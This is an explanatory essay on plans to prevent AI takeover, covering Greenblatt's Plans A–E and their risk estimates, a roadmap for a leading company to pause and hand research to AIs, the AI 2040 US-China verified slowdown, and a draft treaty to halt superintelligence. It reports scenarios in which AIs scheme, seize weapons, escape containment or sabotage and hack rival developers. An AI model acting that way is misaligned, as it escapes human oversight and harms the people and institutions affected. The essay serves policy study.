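If Congress passes no such law, a careful company that is ahead of its rivals can still use its lead to work on safety. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has estimated how much that would help.

### Greenblatt's five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) distinguishes five levels of willingness to prevent an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. Each level leaves a different amount of time for safety work. The table combines these lead times with Greenblatt's estimates of the risk, which Charbel Raphael lists in a critique.

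| Plan | Who makes the effort | Lead to spend on safety | Risk of AI takeover | Chance of this scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, working together internationally | About 10 years | 7% | 5% |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 13% | 10% |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | 20% | 25% |
| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | 45% | 45% |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | 75% | 15% |

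Weighting each risk by the chance of its scenario gives a total takeover risk of about 38%. Plans D and E account for more than four-fifths of that risk.

In these estimates, the first few months reduce risk the most. Going from Plan D to Plan C lowers the risk by 25 percentage points. The one to three years of Plan B lower it by another 7, and the ten years of Plan A by only 6 more. But a company willing to use up its lead is probably more careful in other ways too, so the extra months can't explain all of the 25 points. The estimates are also one researcher's judgement, and others who have thought about the same plans disagree.

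### When the leader pauses

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen have since written what they describe as a very rough draft of a roadmap for Plan C. It accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario about delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, released the scenario in July 2026. The scenario's main proposal is an agreement between the United States and China. The roadmap explains what a responsible company could do without such an agreement.

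The roadmap assumes that this company is in the lead, its rivals would overtake it within 1 to 12 months if it stopped, and its managers will accept large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. It also covers the case where the US government regulates as strictly as it can without falling behind China, which makes a lead of several months much more realistic. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultancy's guide to the scenario, reports that the AI Futures Project had expected a gap of three to nine months between the leading companies in 2025 but found a gap of zero to two months. A company acting alone might therefore have a lead of a month or less to use, unless a government slowed its American competitors as well.

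Greenblatt and Larsen would have the company keep improving its AI until the AI can take over both AI research and safety research, and only then stop making it more capable while people and AIs work on making it trustworthy. Larsen is 80% confident that AI at this level would make AI research 5 to 100 times as fast as it is without AI.

The reason for waiting is that more capable AI can do more safety work in each month of the pause, and researchers can study systems closer to the ones they are worried about. This is a bet that the danger stays fairly low until then. Going beyond this capability level before the handoff would help less, because progress would be limited by how fast people could understand and check the work of even more capable AI.

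A company with an unusually large lead could pause earlier. It might also have to if it could no longer control its systems. But Greenblatt and Larsen would accept some risk of losing control early on to have more time just before the handoff.

In the meantime, the company should use its AI to gain more time. Its systems could design devices for verifying international agreements, search for covert projects, or produce demonstrations that persuade governments to slow down. They could even develop weapons that help a country extend its lead, though this is dangerous, partly because misaligned AI might take control of the weapons. If the company catches its own AI scheming, it should tell the public and use the evidence to argue for an international slowdown. Much of Plan C's approach to less careful developers is therefore an attempt to move from Plan C to a better plan.

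Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to do worse than this. They think companies will probably race past the level at which they should pause and never decide to hand anything off. Instead, they expect people to become too slow to follow what their AIs are doing.

### Why the AIs need some of the lead

After the company hands off to its AIs, they have to align each new generation of AI while staying strong enough to deal with whatever less careful developers build. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which Greenblatt co-wrote in 2026, treats the effort of keeping new generations trustworthy as a tax on capability work. The tax might be negligible, or safety might take ten times as much effort as capability. If the tax is high, the AIs will advance more slowly than a rival's AIs that put less effort into safety, so they need a head start.

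Redwood Research guesses that if the AIs start out aligned and competent, they have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month. If they make research 30 times as fast, that month would bring as much progress as two and a half years at the old pace. They might also gain time by negotiating with rivals, arguing for regulation, publishing better alignment methods or sabotaging other projects. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that aligned AIs might slow progress within a couple of weeks, because the speed would frighten them and they would be better than people at negotiating, though negotiation would still require rivals who are willing to make a deal.

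An example with invented numbers shows why the company shouldn't use its whole lead for the pause. Suppose it is six months ahead. A five-month pause gives it a 60% chance of having AIs that are ready for the handoff, and a six-month pause gives it a 65% chance. If AIs that are ready succeed 90% of the time with a month of lead left but 50% of the time with none, the company's chance of success is 54% after a five-month pause and about 33% after a six-month one.

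A real company would have to guess these probabilities. Redwood Research expects it to have a poor idea of how much time its AIs will need. The company could see signs of scheming, which would be a reason to pause for longer, while a rival is catching up, which would be a reason to pause for less time. In a comment on *Types of Handoff to AIs*, one of the Redwood post's writers says it may well be right to hand off even when there is a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, because the alternatives are worse.

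### How much risk remains

According to the roadmap, the most likely result of Plan C is arguably still a takeover by misaligned AI. The company has only months, will sometimes go ahead despite a substantial risk because its rivals are more dangerous, and may never find out how large the risk is. It is also likely to be biased towards going ahead.

*AI 2040*'s contributors disagree about the risk of takeover under Plan C. Hamamoto reports that Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's executive director, put it at roughly 70%. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean put it at about half, Brendan Halstead at about a third, and Greenblatt at about 20%. The roadmap's warning therefore fits Larsen's estimate much better than his co-author's.

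They agree more closely about how much spending the lead would reduce the risk. Greenblatt's estimate is 25 points higher if companies race, as in Plan D, than under Plan C (45% versus 20%). Kokotajlo's is 20 points higher (90% versus 70%). In a separate comparison of the plans, Lifland's is 15 points higher (75% versus 60%). These estimates don't all rest on the same assumptions, but they suggest that spending the lead is worthwhile whether you think alignment is fairly easy or very hard, although a pessimist would still expect a much larger remaining risk than an optimist would.

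One reason for pessimism is that AI may speed up safety research less than capability research, because safety work is harder to check. In one of his estimates, Greenblatt assumes that if AI makes capability research *x* times as fast, it makes safety research about x^0.6 times as fast. If this still holds when the company pauses, Larsen's range of 5 to 100 for AI research implies that a month of pause would produce about 2.6 to 16 months of ordinary safety work. A rival that reached the same level and kept going would make 5 to 100 months of ordinary capability progress in a month.

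Companies may also not pause for long enough. In *AI 2040*'s version of Plan C, as Hamamoto describes it, the leading American company pauses reluctantly while its competitors catch up and China gets closer. The companies then tell the president that they can spend 20% of their compute on safety research and still move comfortably faster than China, and they go back to letting AI improve AI. *AI 2040* calls Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan", because safety teams would be too small, too rushed and too optimistic about their own work. Five of its authors put the chance of anything like Plan C at between 10% and 20%, and of Plan D at between 25% and 50%.

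### Sharing the solution or outrunning everyone

Less careful developers will still exist after a successful handoff. The roadmap sketches four ways the leading company, or the AIs it has handed off to, could keep them from creating a misaligned superintelligence.

In the most attractive scenario, the leading developer finds an alignment solution that keeps working as AI gets more capable, and shares it with its competitors. If the solution is cheap, they adopt it, and the world ends up with many developers that all have aligned AI, without anyone having to seize power or pass a law.

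The leader needs enough time for its competitors to adopt the solution before their own AI becomes dangerous. The roadmap doesn't say how long this would take. OpenAI adopted Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse after two months, and Meta did after about a year. The leader's AIs might speed up adoption by adapting the solution to each competitor's systems.

If the solution remains expensive, the competitors racing hardest won't use it, even though they need it most. Sharing the solution also does little about misaligned open-weight models already in use.

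If the solution is too expensive to share, the leader could instead try to stay ahead of all its competitors. According to the roadmap, competitors that refuse the solution will, with high probability, end up with AI that nobody controls. The leader's AIs would have to become strong enough to contain that AI, first by improving their own software and then by quickly building new physical technology. Redwood Research thinks staying ahead would by default mean leading in industry and military strength as well as in AI. A small advantage might not be enough if attack is easier than defence.

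The extra work this solution requires also slows the leader down. With a 100% alignment tax, the leader spends as much effort on safety as on capability, which would roughly halve its speed. If its rivals progress as fast as the leader would without the tax, a one-month lead would last two months. If safety took ten times as much effort as capability, the lead would last only a few days more than one month. The leader would have to build an overwhelming advantage within that time.

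Even if it succeeded, a private company would control, or at least own, AI that could defeat any army. The AI might be perfectly aligned with what the company's leaders intend, but nobody outside the company would have had a say in those intentions. Other states would probably notice and might attack while they still could.

### Stopping competitors by regulation or sabotage

Using the alignment solution takes extra resources, which could make a developer fall behind its competitors. The roadmap describes two ways regulation could solve this problem. The leader could persuade a government to bar every other company from building such AI, or governments could require everyone to use the solution.

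Both versions need a government that is convinced of the danger and has power over every developer that matters. How quickly governments can act varies widely. Export controls let the US government stop two of Anthropic's models quickly, whereas New York's AI law takes effect more than a year after the legislature passed it. An agreement with China would probably take longer than either, and it could fail over inspections. In *AI 2040*'s version of Plan C, China insists on checking American compliance itself, and the United States refuses to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres.

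Barring all other companies would be simpler than supervising them, because inspectors would need to check only one project closely. But it would give one company a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, and every company that wanted the monopoly would claim to be the responsible one. Requiring everyone to use the solution would avoid that problem but be harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to recognise whether a developer had really applied it.

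Domestic rules would help even without an agreement, though perhaps not much. Lifland considers a plan in which American regulation slows companies by at least two months, without any sabotage of China. Hamamoto reports that Lifland gives this plan a 45% chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover, compared with 40% when the leading company slows down on its own.

The last possibility is sabotage. The leader's AIs could hack competitors' systems or plant secret loyalties in their models, so that the models would serve the leader when it mattered. In the most extreme version, the leader takes over the world by building an army or using extraordinarily persuasive AI.

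The leading company could sabotage its competitors without anyone's consent, and this might take less time than regulation once its AI was good enough. The Hugging Face break-in makes it plausible that AI could penetrate a competitor's network. But Greenblatt and Larsen suspect that AI might become very useful for hacking and military work only well after it has begun to speed up research substantially. The company might therefore have to use up more of its lead building more powerful AI before it could stop anyone. It would also have to trust this AI with weapons or with access to its competitors' systems.

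Even if the leading company sabotaged its rivals competently, it would be seizing power over them, and perhaps over governments, with no legal right to do so. Most people would have good reason to oppose a plan for preventing an AI takeover that ends with a company taking over instead. The rivals might also be more careful than the leader believed. If they knew it was considering sabotage, they would have a reason to hide their work or strike first. The legal and military questions are different when a state threatens to sabotage another state's AI project.

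### A six-month lead, divided

In a hypothetical example, on 1 January a company reaches the level at which it should pause, and its nearest rival will reach the same level on 1 July. The company pauses for four months and hands off to its AIs on 1 May. The AIs spend May aligning a more capable generation of AI and June getting the rival to adopt the alignment solution.

If Greenblatt's assumption about safety research is right, the company can use the four-month pause to do safety work that would ordinarily take between about ten months and five years. That may or may not be enough to solve a problem that nobody has solved. If it isn't, the company can extend the pause only by taking time from the other two steps.

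June is probably too short for the rival to adopt the solution. If adoption took as long as safeguards against biological misuse took to reach OpenAI, the rival would have to start on 1 May, the day of the handoff. If it took as long as the safeguards took to reach Meta, the rival would have had to start the previous July, six months before the company's pause began. The company could share unfinished versions during the pause, which would use up very little of its lead. The rival could then prepare its staff and systems, although it might have to redo some of the work when the method changed.

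An error in the estimated lead would do more damage. Epoch AI's two estimates of the open-weight lag, for example, differ by two months. If the company believes it is six months ahead but is only four months ahead, the rival would reach the dangerous level on the day of the handoff, and the AIs would have no head start.

Finally, suppose the rival refuses the solution because using it would halve the rival's speed. On 1 May the company is still two months ahead. If the company keeps using the solution, it moves at half the rival's speed, and the rival catches up on 1 September. In those four months the company would have to outrun the rival after all, persuade a government to stop it, or sabotage it.

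### Letting a rival overtake

A company could give up its lead. It would stop making its AI more capable, put all its people and compute into safety, and give the results to whichever developer ended up in front. Greenblatt has called this "self-immolation".

Besides freeing up resources, this would make the company's warnings more believable. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* points out that governments may otherwise suspect that a company calling for a slowdown just wants to catch up with the leader. The company's withdrawal might also ease some of the pressure on the leader.

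*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* recommends dropping out of the race mainly to a company that is falling behind. If a company is level with the leaders, it can keep doing useful research, acquire more compute and still drop out later. If it is six months behind a reckless developer that is about to let AI do all its research, it may have only a few months left to influence anything, so it should put all its resources into safety and advocacy now.

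But the companies with the least to lose may also be the easiest to ignore. One reader guessed there was perhaps a 15% chance that the other important developers would listen if the leading company stopped, explained that its AI had done something extremely dangerous and asked governments for help. The reader thought they would ignore a company further behind. Another reader replied that a company shouldn't simply shut down, because spending all its remaining money on safety research and lobbying would greatly increase the total spent on safety.

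For the responsible leader in Plan C, letting a rival overtake is a much larger sacrifice, and it means trusting a developer that is probably less careful. If, as Greenblatt estimates, the risk is 20% when a careful leader uses its lead well and 45% when companies race, the leader's shared research and warnings would have to reduce the rival's risk by more than roughly 25 points for this to be safer than keeping the lead. If the supposedly careful leader would in practice race like everyone else, any reduction would be enough.

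The usual objection is that competitors wouldn't apply the methods properly, so a careful company does more good by keeping its lead. Greenblatt and Larsen think this may be true but warn that it can be self-serving, because it lets a company continue with what it wanted to do anyway. Competitors have copied some safeguards but not others, so their record doesn't settle the question. A company that relies on this argument could test it by offering rivals complete methods and help installing them, then publishing the results.

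Greenblatt and Larsen think that chief executives would almost certainly push to stay ahead, so letting a rival overtake is probably not a realistic option inside most companies. They also find it quite plausible that people will later see letting a rival overtake as the obviously right choice.

### Matching a rival's pace

The roadmap's other alternative applies when Chinese developers advance mainly by using leaked American models and research, and so slow down when American companies do. The American companies could then slow to the pace Chinese developers would keep on their own, without losing much of their lead.

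Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI is 12 months from a dangerous level at the present American pace, and that China on its own could manage 40% of that pace. If American companies slow to China's pace, they take 30 months instead, which gives everyone 18 more months for safety research. They might never have to stop completely. They could also match China's pace until their AI was ready to take over research, and then use their lead to pause.

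The AI Futures Project made a similar argument in August 2026, when it proposed rules for American companies. Hamamoto reports that one option would limit which models the companies can use to automate AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Nine months is at least three times as long as the 60 to 90 days Amodei has in mind.

A leader that slows to match a rival's pace would lose a little more of its lead than the roadmap implies. A rival that relies on leaks can keep copying until it has everything the leader had when it slowed down, so the lead would shrink at first. How far it would shrink depends on how much of China's progress comes from the United States, which researchers disagree about. If China's own developers are faster than American companies think, those companies will find out when they lose their lead.

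No company can use the lead this way alone, either. If Anthropic slowed to China's pace while OpenAI continued at full speed, Chinese developers could copy OpenAI. American companies would have to slow down together, which probably requires government involvement, or at least permission under antitrust law.

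## AI 2040: Plan A, a verified slowdown by the United States and China

An American slowdown can last only as long as the American lead over China, unless China slows down too. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes an agreement, called Plan A, under which both countries slow down and each can check that the other is doing so. It is a detailed version of the plan of the same name in the table by Greenblatt, who is one of the paper's six authors.

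"AI 2040: Plan A" recommends a verified slowdown by the United States and China but doesn't predict one. In its scenario, the two governments reach a deal in 2029, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario assumes that the American government makes good decisions throughout. Other governments are meant to behave believably, which includes cheating when they have something to gain.

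Plan A deals with less careful developers by controlling the chips they need. If the US and Chinese governments know where nearly all the chips are and what they are used for, a developer that doesn't want to use an alignment solution has nowhere to build dangerous AI without it.

### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

*Introducing Plan A* is by Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text but isn't one of its six authors. It explains that the United States and China don't trust each other, so the deal has to be worth having even for a government that expects the other to cheat as much as it can.

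The two governments start with new chips. Only a few companies design AI chips (such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China), and only a few manufacture them (such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China). The governments tell these companies to supply only licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries check that they do.

Then the governments look for the chips that companies have already sold. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that the governments would find 98.5% of existing chips. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo said that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres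 that governments could declare to each other.

Smuggled chips are the obvious gap in the sales records. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, for example through university purchases and shipments via South-East Asia. Nvidia's records may therefore show the wrong owner or country. The Chinese government could track down many of these chips itself, but it would have to admit having them, and it might prefer to leave some undeclared.

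Next, both countries move their chips to licensed data centres. Each country's auditors check that monitoring devices are in place in the other's data centres and that nobody has tampered with them. Rodriguez and Cox say the first devices would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. That is far cheaper than most safeguards that AI companies hesitate to adopt.

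The devices don't exist in usable form yet, and Alexander expects them to take one to two years to develop. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* that if governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let them switch the data centres back on.

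In the early 2030s, companies start training more capable models again, up to a ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek still build and sell the models, and people everywhere can use them. But the companies have to publish their research, including how they design, train and align their models. They keep the parameters secret and their customers' data private.

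In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the ceiling on AI capability at about the level of the most brilliant people. They don't need to have solved alignment, because they rely mainly on keeping the AIs in data centres that even misaligned AIs couldn't escape. The outside connections are so slow that copying a model's parameters over them would take decades. Guards search visitors for storage devices, and AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. Alexander doesn't think any of this would hold a superintelligence, which is why the governments stop where they do.

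Billions of these AIs then work on alignment. Alexander gives them about ten years, although the scenario allows only about five, from the mid-2030s to 2040. Once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Human governments still run day-to-day policy but can no longer start a war or a coup. In the scenario, superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Alexander would let the AIs wait until 2100 if they needed that long to be certain it was safe.

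### What a government could do with hidden chips

The plan assumes that a government might hide the missing 1.5% of its chips and use them to train the most dangerous AI it can. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project calculated that the government would need more than a decade to achieve a decisive military advantage this way.

In one branch of the scenario, a secret Chinese project has compute equal to about 500,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. At the start of 2029, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s, and about half of that compute goes into AI research, so the secret project has roughly 1/200 of the compute that everyone else uses for research at that point.

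A reader asked why the project would need ten years to make the progress that would otherwise have taken the last year or so before superintelligence. The authors replied that compute drives much of AI progress and the project has very little compute. If progress were proportional to compute, the project would need 200 years to match one year of the world's research. Their ten-year estimate is much lower, presumably because the project can read everyone else's research, doesn't have to duplicate work as competing companies do, and can use its own AI to speed up research.

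Hidden chips also wear out. One reader estimated that they last about five years, in which case a ten-year project would need replacements from factories with many foreign inspectors. If the other side had a 15% chance of discovering the project each year, it would have only about a 20% chance of staying secret for ten years. AI 2040 considers it very likely that inspectors would find a project of this size, and expects better lie detectors and monitoring to increase that confidence by 2040.

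The estimate still depends on how much compute dangerous AI needs, which new evidence suggests may be less than people thought. In December 2026, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cited Anthropic's disclosure that most of the models it released that year took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of that rate, the covert project's 500,000 chips could complete such a training run in about six days.

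The project would not necessarily be dangerous within a week. Its government would already have models of that kind when the deal began, and companies use a lot of compute on experiments before the final training run. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, also noted that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that the relevant figure is the compute needed for the more dangerous capabilities. But if every level of capability takes less compute than AI 2040 assumes, the hidden chips will be enough to train more capable models, and the pause will have to be shorter.

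The authors have probably not adjusted their estimate for this. Timewell, a company whose column follows the scenario, checked the list of revisions in late October and found none after 23 September.

### Three limits on the window

The governments can't keep the ceiling low for fifty years and wait for a perfect alignment solution. Alexander gives three main reasons: the deal may collapse, the hidden chips keep working, and training needs less and less computing power, until a small cluster of chips is enough to build dangerous AI.

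International agreements often end early. Alexander cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades, and the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years. If Plan A had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years. At 10% a year, the chance would fall to 35%. After a collapse, the two countries would start racing again from a much higher level of capability than in 2029, and if they hadn't solved alignment by then, they might have less time left to solve it than before the deal.

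The other two limits interact, because hidden chips become more useful as training takes less compute. Suppose that dangerous AI takes *R* times as much compute as the covert project can supply, and that better methods halve this requirement every *h* years. The project will have enough compute after h × log₂R years. With invented values of *R* = 1,024 and *h* = 1, that is ten years, close to the estimate in "AI 2040: Plan A". The table shows how long the window would last if one of its assumptions were wrong.

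| What goes wrong | Window in years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| The project has three times as many chips (4.5% instead of 1.5%) | 8.4 |
| The requirement halves every eight months | 6.7 |
| The deal collapses after five years | 5 |
| A new method immediately cuts the requirement to a hundredth | 3.4 |
| Three times as many chips, faster halving and the new method | 1.2 |

In this simple model, the plan can still work after a fairly bad mistake in counting chips. Missing three times as many chips shortens its ten years by less than two. Faster progress in training methods shortens them more. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves every eight months, so the deal has to slow that progress to keep its ten years.

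As training takes less computation, more people could also cheat. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, again at 40% of its maximum speed, would need about eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations. If the computation required kept halving every eight months, after four years the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about six weeks. The less careful developer could then be a company or a university department, and inspectors can't search every building in the world. Alexander thinks governments have some cheap ways to delay this, but that preventing it might take authoritarian measures or a slowdown of the whole economy.

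He therefore wants the two countries to develop AI as fast as they safely can. The longer people wait for AI that could help prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, the greater the chance that one happens in the meantime.

### Trailing companies, open models and other states

Plan A deals with trailing companies by letting them catch up. Dozens of companies around the world reach the frontier, because they can read the leaders' research and nobody may exceed the capability ceiling. A company that catches up gains little by skipping an alignment solution, since it can't use the time it saves to build something more capable. It also has to show that its models are safe.

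If the deal collapses, however, those dozens of companies will all be close to building superintelligence. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 19% with two developers and 92% with 24. The plan therefore makes each company less dangerous while the deal lasts, but leaves a much worse situation if it ends too early.

The plan does less about open-weight models. Companies wouldn't publish the parameters of new models, but old ones would stay in use. A critic pointed out that people might use newly published methods to make old open-weight models much more capable. Controlling large data centres would limit how far they could take this, but would not affect smaller models that already run on a consumer graphics card. How serious this gets depends on the third limit, the falling cost of training.

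Other states join after the United States and China have made their agreement. In return for following the rules, they get data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Alexander describes them as observers with little real say and thinks the deal could work without them, because no other country can do much with AI. But countries in the chip supply chain matter from the start, and Rodriguez and Cox report that the agreement would eventually include all of them and every country with a major AI programme. Each country would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing.

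As training gets cheaper, more states will be able to build dangerous AI on their own. A state that sees no benefit in membership in 2031 might have enough chips to do so in 2038, so the offer of shared wealth may be more important than Alexander suggests.

### What happens to a country that leaves

A country could also break the agreement openly. To discourage this, "AI 2040: Plan A" proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would put its newest data centres where the other can reach them. If one country left the deal and started to race, the other could destroy those data centres.

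If each country's compute doubled every year from 2030 to 2036, destroying everything they had built since 2030 would leave each with one sixty-fourth of its compute. This is also why "AI 2040: Plan A" calls for AI to improve mainly through more chips and only slowly through better methods. An army can destroy chips, but both countries would still know every method they had published, and those methods would make the remaining chips more useful than they were in 2030.

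The threat works only if each government believes the other would carry it out. Destroying a data centre in another country could start a war, and a government that broke the rules gradually might never give its rival a good enough reason to attack.

### Who decides what is safe

Inspectors can count chips to find out whether a country has hidden any, but counting can't settle whether a training method is dangerous, whether a published paper leaves out something important, or how much evidence of scheming should stop the ceiling from rising. Critics have objected that about half of the deal consists of such questions and that the plan has no clear procedure for deciding them.

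One critic imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new training method. Its model seems slightly smarter than the others, though not on standard tests. By the time American and Indian officials have discussed it, companies in several countries are using something similar. Later, a test suggests that the method makes models more likely to scheme. The American president would have to threaten other world leaders over a small change in a score that few people understand. The critic doubted that such a system could slow research to less than half its normal speed, and expected the companies and countries most willing to bend the rules to gain the most.

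This is a serious problem because it would give less careful developers an advantage even inside the deal. *Plan A* addresses part of it by relying mostly on chips. It accepts that training methods will keep improving to some extent and includes this in its forecast. It also concedes that slowing research will depend mostly on regulators, not just on the duty to publish. National regulation is one of the plan's least certain areas. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, lists topics for further research and asks other people to work out competing plans in as much detail.

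It would help if both governments agreed in advance to suspend any method that either of them considered dangerous. Since they raise the ceiling together, either can presumably block new capabilities by refusing to raise it, which is a safe outcome for at least a few years. But without a rule for suspending methods, companies would keep using a disputed method they had already adopted while officials argued about it.

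### A method that needs little compute

The plan fails if someone discovers how to build superintelligence with very few chips. Some critics think this is likely if researchers are free to share ideas, so they would rather restrict what researchers may publish or teach, as governments do with nuclear weapons research.

The authors reply that sudden improvements of this kind have been rare, and that Plan A would not make researchers look for them harder than they do now. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI is safe. Another participant in the debate noted that restricting the research to vetted American and Chinese experts might not help much. If those experts found such a method, both governments would know about it, and each could use it without the other noticing.

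If there were a 3% chance each year of a discovery that made the chip accounting useless, the chance of at least one such discovery in ten years would be 26%. The discovery would do more harm late in the plan, when the world has many more chips and robots for a dangerous AI to take over.

For that reason, some readers would rather dismantle the factories that make AI chips. Kokotajlo considers this a serious alternative and possibly a better one, but he warns that if the world gave up advanced AI, a covert project with 100,000 chips might be years ahead of everyone. Under Plan A, the same project would gain little because it would be competing with many more capable, monitored AI systems.

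### Whether published research helps cheats

Because companies must publish their research, covert projects get almost everything that honest companies discover. *AI 2040: Plan A* gives several reasons for accepting this drawback. Publication lets other countries see what is happening and lets safety researchers everywhere check each company's methods. It also gives companies less reason to invest in new training methods, because competitors can copy them at once.

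That last effect may be weaker than AI 2040 suggests. A company can still profit from being first, even if only for a few months. Publishing can also attract talented researchers, who like to get credit for their work. If research continued at its normal speed and all of it were public, covert projects would be better off than they are now, when companies try to keep their best methods secret.

If the governments found out in 2033 that publication was helping a covert project, they could stop further publication but couldn't take back anything already in print. They could reduce this danger by requiring companies to publish alignment methods immediately but show methods that mainly increase capability only to inspectors for the first year or two. But inspectors would then have to decide which group each method belongs in, and Karnofsky had already noticed that the two overlap a lot.

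### Whether the two governments would agree

*HowManyAgents's Shortform* (October 2026), an anonymous forum post, called this the key sticking point for any global pause. It predicted that China would ask the United States either to let it catch up completely or to drop to China's level, and found it very hard to imagine that the United States would give up its lead. It added that threats and tighter export controls might only make China retaliate.

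Plan A meets China's demand because Chinese companies catch up under the plan. Alexander thinks China would accept because it is losing the race and would do better with an enforced tie. China also shares some American worries about social disruption and loss of control. One reader replied that a deal can be good for China and still bad for its leaders, who might lose power at home as ordinary people became rich. Another thought those leaders would be in more danger if the United States reached superintelligence first.

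America's agreement is harder to explain, because the scenario assumes a wise president. The president agrees because several alarming advances in AI have made racing more frightening than a tie. Greenblatt gave a Plan A world a 5% chance, and so far neither government has welcomed even Amodei's milder proposals.

Better verification might improve the odds of cooperation. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two countries could work together on more cross-border risks if each were more confident that the other was keeping its commitments. A government that can check its rival's compliance doesn't have to rely on trust, and can answer sceptics at home who call it naive.

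Timing may be as big an obstacle as politics. "AI 2040: Plan A" predicts that companies will probably build AI smarter than people within 1 to 10 years, but the deal in its scenario comes in 2029, only just in time. If such AI arrives in 2028, the two governments will have had no chance to trace the chips or install the monitoring devices.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) therefore suggest a quicker measure. AI companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The companies would then shift most of their compute from making AI more capable to serving customers and doing safety research. In one example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research that makes its AI more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion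 by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, but governments could use it to set up Plan A or an agreement to stop development altogether.

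## States that refuse: an enforced halt and threatened sabotage

Even if the United States and China agree to slow down, a third country might refuse to join, or one of the two might cheat. Two proposals from 2025 address this problem. One is a draft treaty that would halt the development of more capable AI everywhere and let its members use force against anyone who continues. The other relies on each great power threatening to sabotage its rivals' most dangerous AI projects, which requires no treaty, at least at first.

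### Why careful developers would have to stop too

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty article by article, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about alignment. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Members would agree not to build such an AI. They would also give up work that brings it materially closer, because nobody knows how much further progress would produce it.

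The treaty makes no exception for careful developers. Scher and colleagues think nobody, including regulators, knows how to align superintelligence, so no inspector could tell which companies were being careful enough. Any unauthorised training above the treaty's limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

A company that found an alignment solution would therefore have to stop like everyone else. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have been solving problems for years, experts agree that their methods work for superintelligence, and a cautious development project is in place under global monitoring. The United States and China, the first two members of the treaty's Executive Council, would both have to consent to lifting them. Either could block the use of a working solution because it distrusted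 the evidence or was satisfied with the status quo.

The halt could last decades, and the treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because alignment could be very hard and it is difficult to be confident that a solution works. Governments would also need years to prepare for mass unemployment and to stop a few people from gaining too much power.

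One objection to a halt is that AI could do the alignment research much faster, as Hobbhahn's plan and Plan A both assume. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may not be good enough at it, and that better ones are more likely to be dangerous. They call relying on AI for this research "an irresponsible gamble". If they are wrong, their treaty would forgo the AI systems whose research is most likely to end the halt.

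### What the treaty would prohibit

The limits depend on how many operations a developer uses for training.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed only with approved methods and the written consent of American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

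These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took up to 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues set them this low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

The treaty would let people keep using existing models. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the main limit. Many of them were open-weight, and Scher and colleagues don't think anyone could stop people from running those. They would instead limit further training to 10²³ operations, which would take about ten weeks on 16 H100s. But removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation, so an open-weight model that was already dangerous when the treaty began would stay dangerous.

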